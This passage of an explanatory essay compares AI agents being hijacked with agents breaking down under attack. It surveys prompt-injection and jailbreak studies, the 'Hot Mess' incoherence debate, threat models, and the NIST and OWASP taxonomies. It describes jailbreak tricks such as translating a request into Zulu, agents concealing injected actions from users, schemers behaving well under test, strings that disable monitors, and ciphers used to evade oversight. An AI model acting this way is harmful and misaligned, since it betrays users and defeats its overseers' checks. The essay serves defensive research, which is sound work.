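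Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI and how often each use causes harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI increases reporting, but that individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The number of cases companies disclose also depends on how much they spend on detection. A rise in reported hijackings could therefore come from more attacks, more agents or better monitoring.

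Counting attempted attacks avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In 2026 Google searched an archive of public web pages for prompt injections and found that many of the matches were harmless examples in research papers and security articles. It found few advanced attacks, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. But such a scan only finds planted text and can't show whether an agent obeyed it or broke down after reading it. Google's scan also left out social media, where the attack on Grok's wallet took place.

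## Whether failures become more coherent as models improve

Incident records can't show whether stronger models fail more purposefully, because the number of reports depends on many other factors. In a controlled test, researchers can give a model the same task many times and check whether its mistakes are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary errors, not attacks, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting as a "hot mess", with no goal behind their actions.

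### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, while one that gives a different reading each time has variance. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into the same two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For a multiple-choice question, let y be the right answer, written as a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Let f be the model's answer on one run, written the same way, and f̄ the average of its answers over many runs. With squared differences, summed over the options, the two parts are

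bias² = ‖y − f̄‖²

variance = average of ‖f − f̄‖²

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Incoherence ranges from 0, when a model makes the same error every time, to 1, when none of its error is consistent. The main results use a logarithmic measure instead of squared differences, but both gave similar patterns.

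The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten versions of the prompt, each with a different set of example questions, and ran each version three times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 software problems from SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, they treated the list of automatic checks that the repaired program passed as the answer. They also asked models about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

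### Longer reasoning and larger models

For every leading model and task in the study, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be hard. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Raising the amount of reasoning through a model's settings slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

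Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, averaging E answers reduced the variance by a factor of about E and did not change the bias, as theory predicts. An agent usually can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. Results were similar on the hardest GPQA questions, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

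Two other experiments linked greater capability with less consistent errors, but neither tested language models in ordinary use. In one, the researchers trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. In the other, five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but the survey measured opinion, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence.

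Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their summary, they call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding and the effect of model intelligence "inconsistent".

### A hijack and a loop can get the same score

Error-incoherence doesn't work as a way to classify attacks, even though a hijacked model's errors should consistently serve one goal and a broken model's errors should be scattered. To see why, suppose a question has four options, the right answer is A, and an evaluator uses squared error.

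| What the model does under attack | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of the four options at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Loops every time, scored as a fifth outcome | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers B half the time and A otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that always answers B is off by 1 on both option A and option B, which gives a squared bias of 2 and no variance. A model that loops on every run gets the same scores, so the measure can't distinguish a hijack from a consistent breakdown.

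The study's scoring rules would not have helped. Hägele and colleagues treated an unreadable answer as if the model had given all the options equal probability. Under that rule, a constant loop has a squared bias of 0.75, but its variance and error-incoherence are still 0. In the software tests, they counted a run that timed out as having changed nothing, so an agent that timed out on every run would have looked perfectly consistent.

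The last row of the table points to another problem, which is that most hijacks work only some of the time. If an attack changes the answer from A to B in a share p of runs, then

bias² = 2p²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 1 − p

For a hijack that works only some of the time, error-incoherence just restates the attack success rate. A hijack that works half the time gets the same error-incoherence as random guessing, and one that works in a tenth of runs gets 0.9, even though every successful run achieves the attacker's goal.

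The same arithmetic affects ordinary errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it gets a question wrong, its error-incoherence on that question rises as the wrong answer becomes rarer. This may have contributed to the rise in error-incoherence on the hardest questions, where accuracy improved fastest with model size.

An evaluator could compare only the failed runs and check whether they agree with one another. This would distinguish a hijack from scattered errors, even if the hijack rarely worked, but it would not distinguish a hijack from a loop that happens every time. The evaluator would also need to know what the attacker wanted, as in the test by Anwar and colleagues that measured the distance to the attacker's chosen answer.

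### The dispute over what the measure means

RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that a ratio is a poor guide to the size of a danger. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias has an error-incoherence close to 1, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model and explained that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. He still thought a high value would be good news, because an unintended goal would then be unlikely to stay the same across copies of a model or over time. This is some reassurance about harmful plans that need long, steady effort, but less about an injected email, because the attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the private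 files just once.

RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The smallest transformers in the step-by-step experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction unclear and asked whether RobertM meant a difference in intention. The distinction is essential for prompt attacks because a model that falls into the same loop every time and one that is hijacked the same way every time both count as biased.

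Critics also dispute the role of question difficulty. A commenter on RobertM's post thought the main result was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and nobody should expect consistent misalignment to increase with difficulty. The comparison of long and short answers to the same question partly answers this objection. But another critic pointed out that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, whereas a long one could support any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. Sohl-Dickstein called the link with task length "extremely robust", which fairly describes the correlation, but its cause remains uncertain.

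The sharpest disagreement is about scheming, in which a model hides a harmful aim and behaves well under test. RobertM argues that the paper assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, so its failures would count as bias. This is true if the tests include the situations where the schemer acts on its aim. If it always behaves well during testing, its scheming adds nothing to the measured error, and its remaining, unintentional mistakes could make it look like a harmless hot mess.

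RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about model size. RobertM argues that the abstract is selective in what it emphasizes, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replies that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three kinds of experiment. Those two are the survey and the tiny transformers, so the evidence from full-scale language models is mixed, as the revised summary now says.

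Some of the argument was about the word "incoherence". In the comments, one of the paper's authors conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games involves choosing at random, so excellent play could score as incoherent.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a later post on the same forum, suggests ways to find out why a model failed. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. An evaluator can repeat the crucial information just before the decision, or give the agent a way to ask for more. If the failure disappears, the cause was probably missing or forgotten information. The post predicts that forgetting is the most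 common cause but reports no experiment. Repeating the information would suit the newsroom vending machine, whose operators suspected that it had lost track of its goals in a long conversation.

### Model size and resistance to attack

A larger model could be easier to attack because it understands hostile instructions better, or harder because its developer can train it to resist them more effectively. Studies of attacks have found signs of both.

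A model's ability to understand the prompt seems to affect attack success most in very small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that a readable jailbreak called AutoDAN worked 34.3% of the time on a model with 360 million parameters and 61.4% of the time on a version with 1.7 billion, and attributes the increase to better reasoning and instruction-following. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found a similar rise with model size in the Gemma 3 family on document ranking. The pattern was far less regular in the Qwen3 family, where one attack worked 75% of the time on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 3% of the time on the next size up.

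Among mid-sized open models, family often matters more than size. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared models that did at least 90% of harmless tasks correctly, which reduces the chance that an attack failed only because the model was weak. Injections succeeded 47.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 42.5% on a compressed 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only 27.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to resist jailbreaks better (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models, this could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

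The effect of model size also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains per unit of computing power. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, this gain fell by a factor of 19.7 for GCG, which needs a long search, but only 2.6 for JailBroken, which needs little computing power.

Size may help more when developers train models against attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Larger models learned resistance from fewer examples of attacks, but the training took more computing power. For every model in the study, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computing power would help the attacker. The paper suggests that the advantage could shift to the defender if developers keep increasing the size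 of models and the amount of training against attacks.

A fixed attacker should also find a stronger target harder to break. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as the attackers and compared their scores with those of their targets on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper converts each score x, as a fraction, to logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and takes the gap as the attacker's value minus the target's. Its median fitted line is

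logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

On this line, an attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds about 31% of the time. An attacker that scores 90% against a target's 70% succeeds about 82% of the time, and one that scores 70% against a target's 90% succeeds about 4% of the time. The paper infers that human testers will become less effective once models surpass them. Attacks in general may not become less effective, because attackers can use stronger models too.

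*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to break leading models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's score on GPQA Diamond and the attack success rate was only −0.31, which is not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

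Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on stronger models, with rates of 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Attacks that beat a resistant model are also more likely to work on other models. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from the Qwen model in the competition worked on Opus.

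### Skill after redirection

These success rates combine engagement and completion, which may change differently as models improve. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report two scores in *INFUSE* that come close to separating them. They ran 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, with hostile instructions hidden in files and program output. A language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and a program checked for concrete results such as altered credentials or stolen files.

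| Percentage of runs | Attack influenced the agent | Program found the intended result | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9 | 36.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 |
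| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |

The first column has no clear relationship with ability. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the users' tasks when not under attack, but injections influenced GPT-5 about twice as often. Across models, this rate had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores, although the accompanying chart omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

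Ability seems to matter more for whether an agent that acts on an injection goes on to achieve the attacker's goal. The program's rate is about half of the judge's rate for Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 80% of it for GPT-4o mini and 98% for GPT-5. Weak agents apparently often fail after acting on an injection, while strong ones usually succeed.

This comparison is rough because the program also checked runs that the judge hadn't flagged. For GPT-5.4, the program found the attacker's intended result in more runs than the judge flagged for any influence. In a comparison with human ratings, the judge also tended to miss compromised runs.

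GPT-5 was the most successful at combining the user's task with the injected one. It failed the user's task in only 5.7% of attacked runs, so it must have completed that task in at least 78% of the runs that the injection influenced. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated injected instructions as necessary steps and carried them out alongside the user's task.

Haiku 4.5 had the opposite pattern. Injections influenced it in only about 8% of runs, but its success on the user's task fell by 22 percentage points. If the judge is right, following the injections can explain at most about a third of that drop. Agents almost never refused explicitly, so the rest could come from agents that stopped early, accepted a fake error message or broke down. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from one unattacked run of each of 40 tasks.

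Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of influence in the study, at 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance.

The competition separates redirection from the skill of hiding the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases it also met the other conditions, such as concealment. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts. Once redirected, Haiku 4.5 met the other conditions 41.9% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 37.1% and Opus 4.5 23.7%. Opus is the most capable of the three, so its lower rate is probably not due to inability. Training in honesty may have made it more likely to tell the user what it had done.

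Greater capability seems to help a model carry out the attacker's task, which fits the smaller losses that Zhu and colleagues measured when they jailbroke stronger Claude models. It doesn't make every part of an attack more effective, though, because whether a model starts the task depends more on its training. The newest agents from Anthropic and OpenAI rarely started tasks that attackers had placed on web pages.

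Nobody appears to have measured error-incoherence under attack for models of different sizes. The nearest evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who tested how repeatable hijacks were by rerunning attacks that had already worked once. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, about the same as on much more vulnerable models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

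## What the difference means for threat models of more capable systems

Stronger models are better at finishing an attacker's task once they start it, but the newest ones start it less often. A threat model, which sets out who might attack or fail, how, and what harm would result, has to account for both trends. The difference between hijacking and breakdown affects how much harm to expect, whether developers can count on jailbreaks to weaken a model, and what a successful attack shows about the model's own goals.

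### More skill in pursuit of the wrong aim

A broken office assistant mostly fails to act, whereas a hijacked one acts with whatever skill it has. The harm from hijacking should therefore grow as models become more competent. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a simple version of the reasoning. They consider a system that plans with two learned components. One predicts what will happen if the system takes a certain action, and the other predicts how much reward the result will bring:

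p(next state | current state, action)

p(reward | state)

The system uses one component to predict where different plans would lead and another to choose among them. Improving the predictions should lead to fewer clumsy mistakes. But if the component that chooses is systematically wrong, better predictions help the system reach the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that normally help a system cope with new situations may be useless or harmful when its goal is wrong.

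This thought experiment is about goals that a system acquires in training, but it carries over to prompt attacks if a hostile email changes the assistant's goal and leaves its planning intact. The comparison is loose because language models have no obvious division between goals and planning, though it fits the results of the agent experiments.

The thought experiment leaves out that a more capable model may also be better at recognising an attack. For a single attempted attack,

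expected harm = engagement × completion given engagement × harm if completed

Suppose a weak agent starts the attacker's task in 40% of attempts and finishes 20% of those, while a strong agent starts it in 5% and finishes 95% of those. With these invented figures, attacks succeed in 8% of attempts against the weak agent and 4.75% against the strong one. But operators tend to give stronger agents more access, so a successful attack on one can do more harm. If it does ten times as much, the expected harm per attempt is about six times as high for the strong agent as for the weak one. Whether hijacking gets worse as models improve therefore depends partly on how much access operators give them.

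### When a breakdown does more harm

Failing to act is harmless only if nobody depends on the action. An assistant that gets stuck in a loop while handling an email wastes a few minutes of an employee's time, but a system that got stuck while ordering a hospital's medicines could endanger patients. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents, but this is not reassuring, since industrial accidents can kill people.

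Breakdown is especially dangerous in a system that other safeguards rely on. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that most proposals for making advanced AI safe use helper systems to train or check the main one. A helper might score the main system's answers during training, or look for hidden faults afterwards. If the main system can exploit weaknesses in the helper, the proposal fails. The researchers estimate, without measuring it, that this risk is high when the main system learns by maximising the helper's score, and low to medium when the helper only audits the result.

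The essay discusses exploitation in general and does not separate hijacking from breakdown. A breakdown in a helper model can give the main system a wrong goal. For example, the essay mentions reward models, which score a language model's answers, that gave high scores to gibberish. Such a reward model is judging badly rather than pursuing a new goal, but a language model that learns from its scores could come to pursue gibberish.

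A similar problem can arise after training. Suppose a second model reads the office assistant's outgoing messages and blocks any that contain private files, and an attacker finds a string that makes this monitor loop without giving a verdict. If the software then sends the messages anyway, breaking the monitor is as useful to the attacker as hijacking it. If the software holds the messages, the files stay safe, but the attacker can stop the company's email. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that detectors built on language models may fail in the same cases as the models they watch, so one string might disable both.

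Greater competence won't necessarily eliminate breakdowns. The FAR.AI essay describes attacks on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. The same opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although searching 2,048 is enough for strongly superhuman play. The attacks did not change KataGo's goal of winning, so these were failures of capability. The result is good evidence that an attacker can make a system break down even if it is excellent on average, although the attacks used Go moves rather than prompts.

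How easily people can undo the harm may matter more than which failure caused it. By the essay's standard, the problem of attacks would be solved if nobody could use them in practice to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still temporarily divert most of a system's resources. A restart usually fixes a breakdown that leaves a system stuck in a loop, but nobody can recall private files once a hijacked agent has sent them. A breakdown could also cause irreversible harm if it disabled a monitor for even a minute and let a dangerous action through.

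### Relying on jailbreaks to weaken a model

A developer might argue that a dangerous model is safe to release because anyone who jailbreaks it will get poor answers. To use this argument in a safety case, the developer would have to show that the loss of ability is large for every attack that gets past the safeguards, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. An average loss isn't enough, because an attacker can choose the method that reduces the model's ability least. The loss would also have to occur on harmful tasks, not just on harmless substitutes. And the model's remaining ability would have to be too low to be dangerous, which a percentage loss can't show by itself.

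Zhu and colleagues recommend that risk assessments make no allowance for jailbreaks weakening a model's ability unless someone has tested the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. Even then, the allowance would cover only the attacks tested. Their strongest model configuration lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the attack that best evaded Anthropic's classifiers, so a jailbreak can evade safeguards and leave a model's ability almost intact.

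An attacker can also make up for some lost accuracy by trying again. If a jailbreak cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 50%, three independent attempts will include at least one right answer 87.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875

Extra attempts help only an attacker who can tell which answer is right. Someone looking for a software flaw can often test an answer by running the code. Checking a step in a biological procedure may take skilled laboratory work, so a loss of accuracy offers more protection there. Models also tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra attempts are less useful than calculated.

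The agent experiment by Zhu and colleagues is the best support for relying on a loss of ability to limit harm. The jailbroken agent lost 40% on average, far more than the 8% to 15% the same model lost on question-and-answer tests, so harm that requires many steps may be harder to achieve with a jailbroken model. However, the researchers tested only one model, with 30 tasks for each jailbreak, so the experiment can't show whether the loss shrinks in stronger agents as it did on the question tests. Part of the agent's loss came from an attack whose text displaced the agent's instructions, and an attacker could rewrite that text.

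The result suggests a more promising argument for a safety case. A monitor can easily read the work of an agent that uses plain text, and an agent that works in cipher may perform worse. Morse code, for example, lowered the agent's score by 60.7%. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned badly in ciphers that they could translate accurately. A developer could therefore argue that a jailbroken agent will be either easy to monitor or less capable. A simple letter-substitution cipher hardly weakened the agent, but a monitor could decode it. This argument requires that the monitor reads everything and keeps working under attack, and that attackers don't find a cipher that the agent can use well but the monitor can't read.

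### Whether a hijack reveals the model's own goals

It is hard to tell whether a hijacked model is pursuing an aim that the attacker supplied or a harmful one that it would pursue unprompted, though some people take a successful hijack as evidence that the model had bad goals all along. *Eliciting bad contexts*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, is about the second kind of aim. A model might behave well in one situation but "know" in some sense that it would lie, or plant a security hole in code, in a related one. The post calls for a method that starts from the harmless situation and finds the harmful one. It might find an input that makes a monitor deliberately overlook another model's attack. Researchers could then confirm the result by running the model and reading what it writes.

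Jailbreaks make this search harder to define. The post concedes that a model vulnerable to jailbreaks may always have inputs that cause bad output, even if the model is "not misbehaving" in some sense. A commenter cited a result showing that someone who can freely set the numbers representing a single position in the prompt can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Ordinary text gives an attacker less control, but it is still unrealistic to require that no input ever leads to bad behaviour.

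The commenter suggested looking for sustained bad behaviour instead. One bad sentence would be less worrying than a model that moves from one situation where it acts badly to the next, as it would while carrying out a plan to take control. Another participant replied that a strong jailbreak could also cause a long run of bad behaviour in a model without harmful intentions. This participant thought the question should be whether the model would behave this way "of its own accord", on inputs that nobody had designed to attack it. Neither of them had a complete definition.

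If the email tells the office assistant which files to send and where, the aim came from the email, and obeying it would be weak evidence of any hidden goal. If the email merely mentions a password and the assistant uses it, unasked, to read colleagues' salary records, that would be much stronger evidence that the assistant has a harmful aim of its own. The more of the aim an input supplies, the less the behaviour reveals about the model's goals. In an extreme case, Geiping and colleagues used an unreadable string to make Llama 2 produce digits they had chosen, so the output was evidence only of what the researchers wanted.

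*Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that jailbreaks reveal a problem with a model's goals. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned a different objective. The post notes that developers have trained models extensively not to help people cause serious harm, and that models seem to know this rule. Yet a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if the user translates it into Zulu, puts it in the past tense or places it in a data file. The post concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule. This is a form of goal misgeneralisation, as when an agent trained to collect a coin learns to run right instead.

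One objection in the comments is that many jailbreaks make the model play a different character, so the usual assistant may have good values but no longer be the one answering. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Another objection is that some jailbreaks are confidence tricks. In a well-known example, a user claims that their dead grandmother used to recite the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. A model that believes this is gullible, which is a weakness in capability, but its values may be fine. Someone replied that many jailbreaks contain no such lie. For example, translating a request into Zulu gives the model no false reason to think that answering is harmless.

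These examples support a narrower conclusion than the post's title suggests. If changing the language of a request gets a dangerous answer, the model isn't dependably committed to avoiding harm. But the user still asked for the harmful content, so the answer doesn't show that the model would seek to cause harm unprompted. The translated request might also fall outside what the model's safety training covered, in which case the model failed to apply the rule rather than pursued a different goal.

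Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong post first said that the right prompt could make such behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another replied that the existence of such prompts doesn't make defence impossible. A correct password also opens a secure system, but the system is safe if the password is too hard to find.

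Where the aim came from makes little difference to the employee whose files are gone, because the assistant competently pursued the wrong goal either way. The FAR.AI essay similarly argues that a hostile state might trick even a future system with good intentions into acting against people's interests. The source of the aim matters more for prevention, because removing the hostile email stops a hijack but would not make a model with its own harmful aim safe.

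### How security taxonomies divide the failures

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. For generative AI, it lists availability breakdown and three other objectives. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system do its intended job badly and produce output that serves the attacker. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information, and misuse enablement gets around limits the system's owner has set. Goal hijacking can serve any of the four objectives. For example, an injected instruction can disrupt availability by giving the model a slow task to finish before it answers the user.

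OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) separates Agent Goal Hijack, with EchoLeak as an example, from Rogue Agents, which covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. None of the ten category titles refers to a loss of availability. The closest is Cascading Failures, in which false signals spread through automated systems and do increasing damage.

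OWASP also has a list for language-model applications in general. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and has a separate category for "unbounded consumption", which would cover a model that never stops generating text. This edition also expands its mappings to other frameworks, including NIST's (OWASP, 2026).

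The table applies these categories to the office assistant. Neither body classifies these exact cases, so the placements are inferences from their descriptions.

| What happens | NIST | OWASP | Aim and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant forward private files | Privacy compromise | Agent Goal Hijack | Aim changed, ability kept |
| An email tells the assistant to repeat a phrase forever, and it obeys | Availability breakdown | Agent Goal Hijack | Aim changed, ability kept |
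| A meaningless string makes the assistant loop | Availability breakdown | Unbounded consumption | Aim kept, ability lost |
| The assistant leaks files in pursuit of its own aim, with no attacker | Outside the taxonomy, which covers attacks | Rogue Agents | Wrong aim from training |

NIST puts both loops in the same category, although one assistant is obeying an order and the other has broken down. OWASP's list for agents separates the obedient loop from the meaningless string but groups it with file theft, which does a very different kind of harm. A threat model can use either list to describe the harm, but it should also record whether the assistant's aim changed and whether it remained capable, because these affect which defence will work.

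An attack that begins as a competent hijack of one agent could also end as a breakdown in several others. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the results too much.

### Why the defences differ

A rule against repeating phrases can stop most loops, as the experiments on Qwen and similar models showed, but it doesn't stop an assistant from forwarding the private files in one well-written message. When the assistant loops because an email told it to, the rule can stop the loop but still leaves the assistant open to the attacker's instructions. The attacker can instead ask for a long series of different useless actions, or for the solution to a laborious decoy problem, neither of which requires repetition. A limit on total output or spending would catch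 more of these cases, but the employee still wouldn't get a summary.

Training a model to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over commands in a web page or email is a more direct defence against hijacking. Vassilev and colleagues list this training among the defences against injected instructions. But a glitch token contains no command, so a model that always follows this priority could still produce nonsense after reading one. A defence that makes the model pay less attention to untrusted text, like the gates that Shilov and colleagues trained, might help with both failures. They tested the gates against injected instructions, not against strings that cause collapse.

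The form of the attack matters as well as its effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that reword the input or split it into different tokens. An adversarial suffix often depends on its exact tokens, so rewording could stop it from working whether the attacker built it to hijack the model or to make it loop. A plain instruction to forward the files would probably still work, because a faithful rewording keeps its meaning. Rewording also takes extra computation and can make the model's answers worse.

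No current defence stops every attack, so operators also need to limit the damage. TechRepublic reports that OWASP recommends "least agency", giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. Vassilev and colleagues suggest dividing work between models with different permissions. If the model that reads strangers' emails can't open private files or send messages, an attacker who hijacks it can do much less. These restrictions do little for an employee whose assistant has stopped working. In that case, the operator needs software that detects the missing summary and a person or second system that can take over. If a monitor fails, messages should wait until a replacement has checked them.
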